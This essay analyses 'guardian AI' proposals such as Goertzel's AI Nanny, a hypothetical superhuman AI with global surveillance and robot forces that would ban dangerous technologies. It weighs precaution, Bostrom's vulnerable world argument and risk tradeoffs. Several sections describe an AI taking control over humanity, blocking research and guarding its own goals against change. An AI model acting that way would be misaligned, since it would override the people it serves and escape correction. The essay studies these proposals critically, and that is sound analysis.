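# Overprotective guardian AI: the risks of forbidding new technology for safety's sake

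## Guardian AI, strong precaution and the idea of a technological freeze

A guardian AI is a hypothetical artificial intelligence with the power and mandate to protect humanity from catastrophe, including by stopping people from doing dangerous things. The idea comes from a wider discussion of technologies that might one day kill very large numbers of people, such as engineered viruses, molecular machines and AI itself. If small groups with modest means could use these technologies to wreck civilization, treaties and human police might not be enough to stop them, so some writers have proposed giving the job to an AI.

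The main objection to banning a dangerous technology is that the ban can prevent one catastrophe but leave humanity open to another. Suppose a guardian bans the genetic engineering of viruses, because the methods that yield a vaccine can also yield a weapon. For three hundred years, nobody makes the weapon. Then a new virus passes from bats to people, spreads through the air and kills most of those it infects, and only the banned field could have produced a vaccine in time. If the outbreak was more likely than the attack, or worse, people would have been safer without the guardian.

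The example assumes that the virus arrives while the ban lasts, that researchers free of the ban would have found the vaccine before the outbreak without first producing the weapon, and that the guardian has no vaccine of its own. Most disagreement about guardian AI concerns one of these assumptions, and it has produced roughly three positions. Some writers would forbid a dangerous technology until somebody shows that it is safe. Others treat a ban as another source of risk, to be weighed against the risk it removes. A third group would allow protective technologies and hold back the rest, or stop everything for a limited time.

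### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The idea's best-known name, "AI Nanny", comes from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), which is about the singularity. *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers's 2012 reply to commentators, defines this as a rapid increase in intelligence to far above the human level, as each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. Goertzel thought that something like this was probably near and that nobody knew how to make it turn out well. He proposed first building a more limited machine to keep order while people worked on that problem.

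The machine would be "mildly superhuman", though the adverb covers a lot: Goertzel suggests a mind as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance, online and in the physical world, and it would control a huge force of robots, with connections to robot factories, self-driving cars and the automation systems of buildings. Its makers would give it an explicit set of goals:

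- to leave those goals unmodified, and to avoid any rapid change in its own intelligence;
- to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years;
- to help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of common resources;
- to prevent the development of technologies that would threaten its ability to do the rest;
- to avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them in advance;
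- to stay open to the suggestion, from thoughtful humans, that it is misinterpreting its goals.

Goertzel rests the case for an AI nanny on five premises. The first is that halting the advance of technology is impracticable. The second and third are that, as technology advances, individuals and small groups can do more damage with less money and less intelligence, and human institutions become less able to watch for it. The fourth is that a nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could be relied on to bring about a good singularity. The fifth is a value judgement that a permanent or very long constraint on new technology is undesirable, so Goertzel already grants part of what his critics say. He wanted breathing room, and he chose the word "nanny" because a nanny leaves when the children have grown up.

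Goertzel (2012), in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, considers a nanny designed either to prevent the singularity permanently or to delay it until people better understand how to bring it about safely. The 2011 essay argues only for a temporary nanny, but Goertzel calls its 200-year limit somewhat arbitrary and says people could launch the nanny again for another couple of centuries if the hard problems were still unsolved. If they solved the problems after 20 years, they would still have to wait the other 180. He considers this a minor drawback, since nobody will be dying in the interim "if the AI Nanny is working well", a condition that a critic will want to question. Goertzel also imagines someone asking what happens if people spot a fatal flaw shortly after the launch, when they can no longer undo it, and replies only "Oops."

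Goertzel expects two centuries of research and development under the AI Nanny's protection, so his proposal is not a general ban on new technology. The nanny also has standing orders to fight disease, so in the virus example it should have been working on vaccines all along. The objection therefore applies much more strongly to a cruder guardian than to his.

He was not campaigning for it, either. He wrote that the idea irritated him and that he was issuing a "call to brains" rather than a call to arms. More recently, Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate programme on AI risk, introduced him as an optimist who wants advanced AI to come from open, decentralized development. The image of a benevolent machine ruler has persisted after his interest in it faded. *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog post named after a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan, observes that the poem's best-known line now calls to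 mind humanity in the arms of a powerful and loving AI dictator. The post discusses the image's appeal and does not describe a working system.

### Whether a guardian is easier to build than the thing it guards against

Goertzel's fourth premise, that an AI nanny is the easier machine to build, has drawn two replies. Both apply to any guardian AI, whatever it permits or forbids.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued in a paper for a collection on the singularity that building a safe nanny AI would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of "friendly AI", according to a summary on LessWrong, a forum much concerned with AI risk. A friendly AI is one with superhuman abilities whose goals remain good for people. Goertzel expects his nanny to be easier to build, mainly because it does not rewrite itself, so its makers need not guarantee that its goals will survive repeated self-improvement.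 They would still have to define "protect humanity" precisely enough that a machine much cleverer than they are would not carry out the instruction in a way they would hate. Goertzel calls this a tough problem without a perfect solution. His safeguard is to give the nanny the goal of staying open to correction, but he admits that it might misread that goal too. If Muehlhauser and Salamon are right, the guardian is much less appealing as a stopgap, because anyone able to build it safely would be close to building the friendly AI it was supposed to give people time to develop.

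Chalmers argues that a nanny AI would probably be obsolete by the time it was finished. A nanny is harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence because it also needs restraints, so by the time one project finishes a nanny at level *n*, another will probably have an ordinary AI at level *n* + 1. The argument assumes that the rival projects have similar resources. Chalmers allows that a worldwide effort far larger than any competitor might avoid this problem, but he doubts that the coordination is feasible and notes that a single breakaway project could leave the world worse off than if nobody had tried. He still thinks the idea deserves serious consideration.

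The objection from the virus is that the instruction given to the guardian is itself the problem, so it does not depend on either of these replies. It applies even if people build the guardian, the guardian outclasses every rival and it does exactly what they told it to do.

### Weak and strong precaution

A guardian AI needs a rule for deciding what to stop, and the obvious candidate is the precautionary principle, a family of rules from environmental law. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), reports that versions of it appear in at least fourteen international documents. These versions range from nearly uncontroversial to very demanding.

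The weak form of the precautionary principle holds that uncertainty does not justify inaction. Its standard text is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). The states agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. Governments must still consider what those measures cost, and the rule does not specify who bears the burden of proof.

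Strong precaution forbids an activity that might cause serious harm until it is shown to be safe. An early statement of this rule is in the *World Charter for Nature*, a declaration that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982 by 111 votes to 1, with 18 abstentions. Under paragraph 11(b), proponents of activities likely to pose a significant risk to nature must demonstrate that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage. This is a demanding test, but it still weighs benefits against harms. The final clause is the strong rule: "where potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed." In that case, no expected benefit, however large, can justify the activity. In 1998, a group of scientists, officials and activists who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin explicitly placed the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity rather than on the public.

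The difference between the two forms can be modest for a national environment agency, because the agency reviews one pesticide or one dam at a time and a legislature can overrule it. It is enormous for a guardian with power over all research. Nobody fully understands the adverse effects of a technology that does not exist yet, so a guardian that applied the last clause of paragraph 11(b) to every new technology would block nearly all of them. The result would be a technological freeze, a state in which no substantially new technology is developed or used. The freeze would also be hard to leave, because people usually learn whether a technology is safe by doing research on it. If the rule covers that research, nobody can produce the proof needed to lift the ban. Sunstein makes a more radical objection, that the strong form also forbids inaction and so gives no guidance at all.

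A guardian AI does not have to adopt strong precaution. If it followed the Rio rule, it could still stop a research programme on incomplete evidence, but it would first weigh the danger against the drawbacks of stopping, including lost defences.

### The vocabulary of risk

That comparison involves a risk-risk tradeoff, a case in which reducing one risk creates or raises another. A drug that lowers blood pressure may make an elderly patient more likely to fall, so a sensible doctor considers both risks. In the virus example, the two risks are an attack with an engineered weapon and an outbreak without a vaccine.

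The risks at issue are mostly existential, meaning that they threaten human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A guardian AI that kept humanity alive but froze its technology at one level forever might itself cause such a loss. That depends on how much of a good future needs new technology, and people disagree about this.

Writers on the subject also distinguish between natural risks, such as asteroid impacts, very large volcanic eruptions and new diseases from animals, and human-made risks, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Some risks are partly natural and partly human-made. For example, a virus can come from bats and then spread round the world through air travel.

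The two kinds of risk can be compared by their hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. A constant hazard rate of 1 in 10,000 per year adds up to about a 2 percent chance of catastrophe over the 200 years of Goertzel's AI nanny, even though the yearly rate looks negligible. This is called state risk because it comes from being in a condition and accumulates for as long as one stays in it, while transition risk comes from moving to a new condition.

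When the yearly chances are small, the total hazard rate is close to a sum:

*h* = *n* + *m* + *g*

Here *n* stands for natural catastrophes, *m* for human-made ones and *g* for catastrophes that the guardian itself causes, through error or breakdown. The natural term is *n* = *f* × *d*, where *f* is the yearly chance of an event large enough to threaten everyone and *d* is the chance that humanity's defences fail against it. A ban on technology does not change *f*, since asteroids, for example, arrive as often as before. The ban is meant to lower *m*, but it also holds *d* at its present level, or lets it rise if old defences wear out, when continued research might have lowered it. The guardian makes people safer in a given year only if the cut in *m* is larger than *g* plus the fall in *n* that research would have achieved by then.

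Almost everyone in the debate could accept that inequality, because it doesn't specify how large any of its terms are. Someone who thinks engineered pandemics are the overwhelming danger of the coming centuries will expect *m* to far outweigh the other terms, while someone who thinks research will soon reduce *m* without any ban will see little for the guardian to do.

### Four guardian designs

How far a guardian keeps *d* fixed depends on who may still do research and how long the restriction lasts. Four designs cover the main possibilities.

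| Design | May people develop new technology? | May the guardian do research? | For how long? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full freeze | No | No | Indefinitely |
| Guardian-only research | No | Yes, to develop defences | Indefinitely |
| Selective permission | Yes, where the guardian judges the technology protective or harmless | Optional | Indefinitely, case by case |
| Temporary freeze | No, until the ban ends | Optional | Until a set date or condition |

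Real proposals can mix these. Goertzel's nanny combines selective permission with an end date, and it does some research of its own.

The designs lead to quite different outcomes when the virus arrives. Under a full freeze there is no vaccine, and humanity meets the outbreak with whatever medicine it had when the ban began. Under guardian-only research there may well be a vaccine, possibly a better one than human laboratories would have made, but everyone's life depends on the guardian having looked for it and still working three centuries later. Under selective permission, the outcome depends on how the guardian classifies the engineering of viruses, which is both protective and dangerous. If it classifies this work as dangerous, the result for this hazard is the same as under a full freeze. A temporary freeze that ended after fifty years would have left two and a half centuries to develop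 the vaccine, but if people renewed the freeze every time it ran out, they would have had no time to develop one.

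## The case for forbidding dangerous technology by default

People who would forbid dangerous technology by default argue that some mistakes are easier to correct than others. If a guardian AI wrongly forbids a harmless technology, people lose its benefits until somebody corrects the error, but if it wrongly permits a technology able to destroy civilization, there may be nobody left to correct it. They therefore favor strong precaution, however attractive a technology looks. The new virus from bats is a problem for this argument, because in that case a mistaken ban is also fatal.

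### Jonas's rule and Joy's warning

The philosopher Hans Jonas turned this difference into a rule for handling forecasts. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he gave the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of hope where new technology threatened future generations. He called this method the "heuristics of fear". According to *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014), scholars generally accept that the book laid the theoretical foundation for the precautionary principle, although Jonas never used the term.

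Jonas had an answer for people who point out that doomsayers are usually wrong. "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", he wrote, in a passage quoted in the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, and he thought it unjust to mock the alarmists afterwards. He had a point, because quiet years would follow both a ban that prevented a disaster and a ban that nobody needed. For the same reason, a guardian that followed Jonas's rule could never learn from quiet years that it was being too strict.

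Some critics object that Jonas builds ethics on an emotion, but Foddai replies in *Euristica della paura e vincolo dell’incertezza* that fear in Jonas's account is a kind of cognition. Jonas's politics are a bigger worry, because he suggested that a benign tyranny might be necessary to stop an ecological crisis. Dinneen reads this suggestion as an exercise in the heuristics of fear, meant to frighten people into changing willingly while they still can. On that reading, Jonas would have wanted the prospect of a guardian AI to frighten people into changing so that one was never needed. His rule also doesn't settle what to do when both forecasts are bad, as in the virus example.

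In *Technology and Humanity Reach Crossroads*, a short talk from October 1999, the computer scientist Bill Joy explained why he thought the coming century would be more dangerous than the last. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons had often required large-scale operations, such as uranium processing, or rare knowledge and facilities. Joy expected the new technologies to be small, portable and usable by small groups, but also to cure diseases and make goods far cheaper. He called only for a discussion of what people want to become.

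Joy went further in an expanded version for *Wired* in April 2000. Dixon (2000), in *Manifest Technology*, summarized its warning that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species. Joy's remedy was relinquishment, or giving up lines of research that are too dangerous to pursue. The next month, *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000) dismissed the idea as unrealistic. This objection is strong against a voluntary ban, which one determined laboratory can undo, but much weaker against a guardian AI, which would have the power to make everyone comply.

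### Bostrom's urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* makes the most developed argument for enforcement on that scale. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

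His main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to make. He imagines that a battery, a piece of glass and a metal object had been enough instead. Szilard could not have persuaded his colleagues to stay silent without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. If the government had closed the physics departments, the expelled researchers would have wondered why, and some would have guessed right. Confiscating all the world's glass and batteries would have been close to hopeless. Even if civilization had collapsed, survivors would have remembered the method or rediscovered it.

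One such invention is enough because the human population is so large. Bostrom thinks it is plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to what he calls the apocalyptic residual, people who would destroy a city or worse even if they suffered greatly for it. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. They would not need to work together, and deterrence would not stop them.

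Education or psychiatry could shrink this group, but Bostrom estimates that halving it would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent. He reasons that nobody knows how destructive the invention will be. One user might be able to kill anywhere from a million people to everyone alive, and he treats each power of ten in that range as about equally likely. The range covers nearly four powers of ten. Halving the number of attackers lowers the number of people they could kill by only 0.3 of a power of ten, so it would prevent devastation in roughly 8 percent of cases.

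Under Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no world authority can reliably solve problems between states, and people's motives vary as widely as they do now. Bostrom sets the threshold for "devastation" well below extinction, at the death of 15 percent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

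Easy mass destruction is only one way for a ball to be black. Bostrom describes three more:

- A technology can reward powerful states for striking first. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, each side in the Cold War would have had reason to attack before the other did.
- A technology can tempt very many people into small harms that add up. Global warming would be like this if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is.
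- A technology can carry a hidden danger that even well-coordinated people miss. In 1954, American scientists calculated that the Castle Bravo bomb would yield about 6 megatons, and it yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. Before the first nuclear test, other calculations had ruled out the ignition of the atmosphere, and those were fortunately correct.

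In the paper, Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it contains none. The thousands of inventions made so far without a black ball are some evidence that black balls are rare, as a critic could point out. But that evidence is mostly about inventions like the ones people have already made, and Joy worried that the next ones would be different.

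### From the urn to worldwide surveillance

Bostrom, who makes the best-known argument for drastic prevention, considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing individuals far more effectively, and governing states far more effectively. He rejects a general halt to technology because it would require nearly ending inventive activity everywhere, and achieving it would cause "permanent stagnation", which he counts as an existential catastrophe in itself.

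Bostrom favours slowing particularly dangerous lines of work, such as cheaper methods of enriching uranium. But a partial restriction does not help once somebody has found the equivalent of the glass-and-battery bomb. States would then have to watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing an attack. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a necklace with cameras and microphones, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". AI would interpret the recordings as they arrived and pass suspicious ones to human officers, who could send a drone or the police. He puts the cost at about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output.

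Surveillance at home would not stop a government that wanted to strike first, and might make that government more dangerous. Bostrom's remedy for this case is global governance strong enough to disarm and inspect states. Some dangers need both surveillance and global governance, since a single country that refused to monitor its citizens could be the source of a pandemic that killed billions. He also doubts that people could wait for the danger to become visible, because a blogger might explain how to misuse a new result within days of its publication, while a surveillance system takes years to build.

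A guardian AI would supply both kinds of control in one machine, so this is a strong argument for having one if the urn does contain a black ball. But Bostrom claims only to give a reason in favour, and he doesn't weigh it against the reasons on the other side, some of which he names. A tyrant could take over a standing surveillance system. A world government would be a single point of failure, and could block experiments that might reveal a better way to live. He adds that with policing and governance in place, it would be safe to continue scientific and technological development in most cases. The argument therefore supports a fairly liberal form of selective permission much more than a ban on all new technology.

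### Can defences do the work instead?

One objection is that people could counter a dangerous technology with a protective one, without invading everyone's privacy. If air filters, rapid tests and vaccines became good enough, releasing an engineered virus would still be a crime, but it would not end civilization.

The Cold War offers some support for the idea that a new technology can reduce the danger of an older one without a world government. Around the mid-1960s, both superpowers acquired forces that could survive a first strike, especially missile submarines, and many strategists believe that this made a surprise attack much less tempting. The protection may have been weaker than it looked, though. Bostrom cites a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, who recalled a period when the Americans knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were.

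Bostrom accepts much of the objection. He says that a period of vulnerability ends when protection becomes affordable, and he recommends differential technology development: speeding up protective technologies, such as outbreak monitoring and air filtration, and slowing dangerous ones. But he argues that this is not a general solution. Some defences may be much harder to develop than the weapons they are meant to stop, and in some fields the attacker may keep the advantage even when technology is as advanced as it can get. He suspects that nuclear weapons are such a case.

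Neither side can show in general whether defences will work, because the answer can differ by technology. A filter may stop a virus but won't stop a bomb. If defences can work, the argument for a guardian only justifies holding back dangerous work until they are ready. If they can't, a guardian under selective permission has to block or police the technology indefinitely. A full freeze does badly in both cases because it also stops work on defences that would have succeeded.

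### The ruin argument

Another argument does not depend on anyone finding a black ball soon. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) borrow the idea of ruin from gambling and insurance in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. A gambler who loses part of his money can win it back, but one who loses all of it has to stop playing, and extinction would be that kind of loss for everyone at once.

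Suppose that a risky activity has a chance *p* of causing ruin each time, and that people repeat it *n* times. If the risks are independent, the chance that ruin has happened by the end is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With the figure that Taleb and colleagues use as an illustration, one in ten thousand, this grows as follows.

| Number of exposures | Chance of ruin by then |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
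| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

An average can hide this. Imagine that each exposure makes a civilization 1 percent richer if it survives. The average gain per exposure is then almost 1 percent, so an analyst who looked at one exposure at a time would approve all of them. After 50,000 exposures, the average wealth of a thousand such civilizations would be enormous, but about 993 of them would be extinct, and all the wealth would belong to the seven or so that happened to survive.

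Taleb and colleagues go beyond telling people to count repeated risks and argue that no finite benefit can outweigh even a small chance of ruin. They measure harm by how much is destroyed and for how long. Because ruin lasts forever, they treat its harm as infinite, and an infinite harm multiplied by any chance above zero is still infinite. In such cases they abandon cost-benefit analysis and require whoever proposes the activity to show that it is almost certainly safe.

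Infinite harm can appear on both sides of the calculation. If a ban on virology leaves even a tiny chance that a natural virus will wipe everyone out, the ban also has infinite expected harm, and the calculation can't rank the two options. The sensible next step is to compare how likely ruin is under each option, which is an ordinary risk-risk tradeoff. The formula in the table applies equally to a civilization that waits, with years in place of experiments.

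Taleb and colleagues have grounds for treating natural risks differently from the risks of new technology. They argue that natural variations mostly stay local and that the earth has survived trillions of them every day for over three billion years, so most natural risks are practically zero. But the earth can survive events that wipe out a species, and they make an exception for the rare mass extinctions that follow meteorite impacts and volcanic eruptions. They also list pandemics among the extreme events that a tightly connected human world makes possible. A civilization that froze its technology but kept its cities and air travel would still be exposed to pandemics, even if the natural extinction rate is low.

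Repeated exposure to a risk makes ruin nearly certain only if the chance per exposure does not fall fast enough. If people learned from each exposure and halved the chance every time, starting from one in ten thousand, the total could never exceed two in ten thousand. Continued research might produce such learning, while a full freeze rules it out for whatever risks remain. In some models, however, stagnation is safe because only new inventions bring danger.

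Taleb and colleagues reserve their rule for harm that can spread through the whole system and cannot be undone, and leave other risks to ordinary risk management. For instance, they would severely restrict genetically modified organisms, but they consider the harm from nuclear energy comparatively limited and better understood. A guardian that adopted their rule would practise selective permission, with a very strict default for technologies of global reach. The guardian would have trouble meeting that standard itself, because it is engineered from the top down, connected to everything and hard to reverse, all features that Taleb and colleagues associate with ruin.

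### What a long delay costs

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argued that the loss from delaying new technology is immense but still worth accepting. His argument addresses people who accept all this but may still feel that centuries without new technology are too much to give up. He started from the losses caused by delay, though later writers often use his title to mean what would be lost through extinction, as EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* observes.

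Bostrom supposes that an advanced civilization could settle the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own. It contains about 10^13 stars, and each might support 10^10 people. Every second of delay would then forfeit more than ten trillion possible human lives. Still, Bostrom concludes that avoiding extinction matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and a delay uses up only a small fraction of that time, whereas extinction forfeits all of it.

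A simplified calculation shows how long a delay even a small cut in extinction risk could justify. If the good future could last *T* years and its value is spread evenly over them, a delay of *D* years loses a fraction *D*/*T* of the total. Cutting the risk of extinction by an amount *r* gains a fraction of about *r*, so the delay is worthwhile when *D* is smaller than *r* × *T*. If *T* is one billion years and *r* is one percentage point, the limit is 10 million years. Bostrom puts the limit at over 10 million. On the same assumptions, the 200 years of Goertzel's AI Nanny would be worthwhile if they cut the risk by more than one part in five million.

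The calculation counts the absence of a possible person as a loss, a premise many people reject. Bostrom discusses a "person-affecting" view, on which only people who exist now, or will exist anyway, matter morally. On that view, extinction would still be a terrible disaster, but it would no longer outweigh everything else. Speed would also matter more, since people alive today might die of old age while waiting for technology that could have saved them. Even a temporary freeze of two centuries would therefore be a very great loss.

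This calculation also depends on waiting being safe. In a note to the later paper, Bostrom grants that if something outside human control destroys civilizations at a substantial rate, the risk accumulates while people wait. If each extra year of waiting adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction, a century cancels the whole percentage point that the delay was meant to gain. At one in a million, the limit is 10,000 years, still far below his figure of 10 million.

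The delay must also reduce the danger, not merely postpone it. If people come out of a freeze with the same institutions, the same knowledge and the same technologies still to discover, they face the same risk as before. Bostrom sets a similar condition when he says that delay is attractive if civilization is getting better at handling dangerous technologies. The argument therefore favours a temporary freeze in which people, or the guardian, use the time to prepare.

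Bostrom's argument for delay does not support a permanent ban. A permanent freeze on all new technology would itself be one of the existential catastrophes he wants to avoid. The case is less clear if the guardian alone can do research. It might develop defences that keep people safe from viruses and asteroids for as long as the sun keeps Earth habitable, but if people could never use new technology for anything else, nearly all of the future that justified the delay would still be lost.

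## The case that strong precaution defeats itself

A permanent freeze would protect people from one existential catastrophe by causing another. Sunstein thinks strong precaution has this problem in general. In *Precautions & nature*, Sunstein (2008) writes that the principle "bans what it simultaneously mandates", because a regulator who applied it consistently would have to forbid everything, including doing nothing.

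### The argument and the arsenic example

The argument has four steps:

1. Strong precaution forbids any option that might cause serious harm, until somebody shows that it is safe.
2. Every option open to a regulator, including leaving things alone, might cause serious harm, and nobody can show that it will not.
3. So strong precaution forbids every option.
4. A rule that forbids every option cannot help anyone to choose.

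Sunstein counts something as a risk only if it has some scientific plausibility, but he sets the threshold low because he thinks the principle's strongest supporters do the same.

One of his examples is arsenic in American drinking water. The limit was 50 parts per billion, and the Clinton administration had sought to cut it to 10. The worst-case estimate was that the old limit caused more than 100 deaths a year, so strong precaution seems to require the new one. But the new limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as five people. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that the expense of removing arsenic had forced some water companies to close and that their customers had then dug wells with worse water.

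The expense may also kill people, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, cites estimates that one person dies for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million that regulation costs. At $200 million a year, that comes to about 29, 13 or 4 deaths a year. Sunstein says the link is disputed, but his argument only needs it to be plausible. Strong precaution then forbids both the old limit, which may kill 100 people a year, and the new one, which may kill 29.

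A regulator who compared the two risks could still choose. She would adopt the new limit if it saved 100 people and killed 13, but not if it saved only five. The estimates are uncomfortably wide, but she knows what she needs to find out. Under strong precaution, better estimates would not help her unless they proved that one option was safe.

A guardian AI that applied strong precaution to virology would also be unable to permit or ban the research, because it could not show that either choice was safe.

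### Two ways to resist the argument

A defender of precaution can deny that every option carries a serious risk. In *Redistributing Risk*, Chris Whipple describes a pesticide whose leading substitute may be no safer, but he also says that many, if not most, safety measures work without conspicuously moving the risk elsewhere. In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, Jonathan Wiener (1998) concludes that three decades of risk regulation had almost certainly done more good than harm. These are good reasons to doubt Sunstein's second step for a narrow ban, such as one on a single paint additive, but the step is much harder to deny for a full freeze, which stops work on every future defence at once.

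The other way to avoid paralysis is to read the rule more literally. The *World Charter for Nature* says that dangerous "activities" should not proceed, and waiting for a virus is arguably not an activity. On this reading, the rule definitely says that laboratories should close and people should wait. This treats the deaths that a ban allows as less important than the deaths that research causes, which is a disputed moral view. It also doesn't help a guardian much, because closing laboratories by force all over the world is an activity on anyone's reading. Nobody fully understands what the effects would be, so the Charter's rule would forbid that too.

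### Why people miss the other risk

If strong precaution forbids everything, it is odd that so many people find its advice clear. Sunstein's explanation is that they see only some of the risks, and he points to several habits of mind:

- People mind a loss more than they value a gain of the same size. A disease caused by a new technology feels like a loss, whereas a vaccine that nobody has invented is only a gain forgone.
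- They judge risks by how easily examples come to mind. Plane crashes cause more public concern than heat waves, and an engineered plague is easier to picture than a crop disease three centuries from now.
- They tend to think of nature as benign and of danger as something that people introduce. For someone who believes this, a world without new technology looks safe.
- They neglect the side effects of a precaution. When a sniper was shooting people around Washington, D.C., in October 2002, some residents drove further to avoid him, and Sunstein thinks it highly likely that some of their precautions put them in more danger.

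A guardian AI need not share these habits, but its makers will have them when they write its list of dangers. They could easily list many weapons and leave out the defences that their bans would prevent.

Sunstein accepts that psychology can also support precaution. Officials may ignore harms that will appear only after they have left office, and many people are too optimistic about their own safety, so a cautious rule might correct for both. This is a reasonable defence of the principle, and close to what Jonas had in mind. But it works only where people underestimate the risk of acting more than they underestimate the risk of a ban. Centuries into a freeze, people could easily underestimate the risk of the ban more, since they would have no experience of the defences they lacked.

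### How one risk replaces another

In *Risk vs. Risk*, Graham and Wiener (1995) propose that regulators look for such side effects systematically. In their terms, the target risk is the danger a regulator sets out to reduce, and a countervailing risk is any danger the remedy creates or raises. Daniel Esty's review of the book, *What's the Risk in Risk?*, describes their four types of countervailing risk, which differ in whether the harm is of the same kind as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people.

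| Type | Kind of harm | People harmed | Example with a guardian AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same | Same | The guardian bans virology to prevent an engineered pandemic, and the people it protected die in a natural one. |
| Risk substitution | Different | Same | The guardian bans genetic engineering to prevent a pandemic, and the same people starve when a new disease destroys their crops. |
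| Risk transfer | Same | Different | A temporary freeze spares one generation an engineered pandemic, but the generation after the freeze suffers it with no better defences. |
| Risk transformation | Different | Different | The guardian bans large rockets to prevent a war, and an asteroid kills people centuries later because nobody can deflect it. |

A regulator should notice offsets most easily, because it is already counting that kind of harm among those people. Risk transformation is much easier to overlook. Graham and Wiener find that regulators often ignore harms outside their mandate, especially when the people affected have no voice in the decision. People who will live five centuries from now have no voice. A guardian instructed only to prevent war would have no reason to count the risk from the asteroid.

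Some changes reduce two competing risks at once, and Graham and Wiener call them "risk-superior." By 1997, according to figures Wiener cites, passenger-side airbags in American cars had saved 164 people and killed 32 children. Weaker airbags would have spared some of the children but saved fewer adults. Airbags that adjusted to the passenger could reduce both risks, and so could putting children in the back seat. Under a full freeze, parents could still use the back seat, but no one could invent the adjustable airbag. Many tradeoffs would become permanent because resolving them takes new technology. Guardian-only research would still allow such inventions.

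A regulator who tried to trace every side effect of every decision would never finish, which is another kind of paralysis. In *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, Wiener (2020) suggests studying a side effect only when the likely improvement in the decision is worth the expense and delay. A guardian could follow the same rule, though a side effect that might cause extinction would justify a very long investigation.

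### Unknown dangers and general capacity

Comparing risks works only for dangers that somebody has thought of. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky was more interested in unforeseen dangers. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing particular dangers, with resilience, the ability to cope with a danger after it appears. He thought anticipation made sense when people understood a danger well and could predict it reliably. Otherwise he favoured resilience, because money and effort spent on preventing the wrong danger can't be used when a different one arrives.

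A simplified calculation shows what this depends on. Suppose that humanity will face one great danger, and that a guardian can name and prevent a share *s* of the possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. Against any danger that does arrive, people have a chance *c* of surviving through general capacity, such as adaptable laboratories, food reserves and skilled engineers. The guardian's bans lower that chance to *c*′. The bans make people safer if

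(1 − *s*)(1 − *c*′) < 1 − *c*

Suppose *c* is 50 percent. If the guardian can name 30 percent of the danger, its bans help as long as general capacity stays above about 29 percent. If it can name only 10 percent, capacity must stay above about 44 percent for the bans to help. But if it can name 80 percent, people are better off with the bans even if they lose all their general capacity. Someone who thinks engineered weapons make up nearly all the danger can therefore accept Wildavsky's distinction and still want a guardian. Nobody can measure *s* directly, because that would require knowing the size of the unknown danger.

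Resilience has a limit, because people cannot recover from extinction. Wiener argues that existential risks are too rare and too destructive for regulators to learn from, and he considers them the strongest case for precaution. This is an objection to relying on trial and error, but a weaker objection to relying on general capacity, which people can build before the danger arrives. A laboratory that has practised on ordinary outbreaks may be able to stop a lethal one the first time.

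A guardian using selective permission would have to approve research broadly to preserve people's general capacity to deal with surprises. If it approved only research with a stated protective use, it would block work whose protective use nobody had discovered yet. Guardian-only research leaves one machine to deal with every surprise, and a full freeze leaves people with whatever general capacity they had at the start.

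### Versions that limit precaution to catastrophes

Defenders of precaution have mostly answered Sunstein by narrowing the principle. Many philosophers doubt that a single consistent precautionary principle exists, but *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) observes that a growing number defend one for possible catastrophes. A regulator with such a rule could ignore the ordinary drawbacks of a ban and ask only whether it prevents a disaster.

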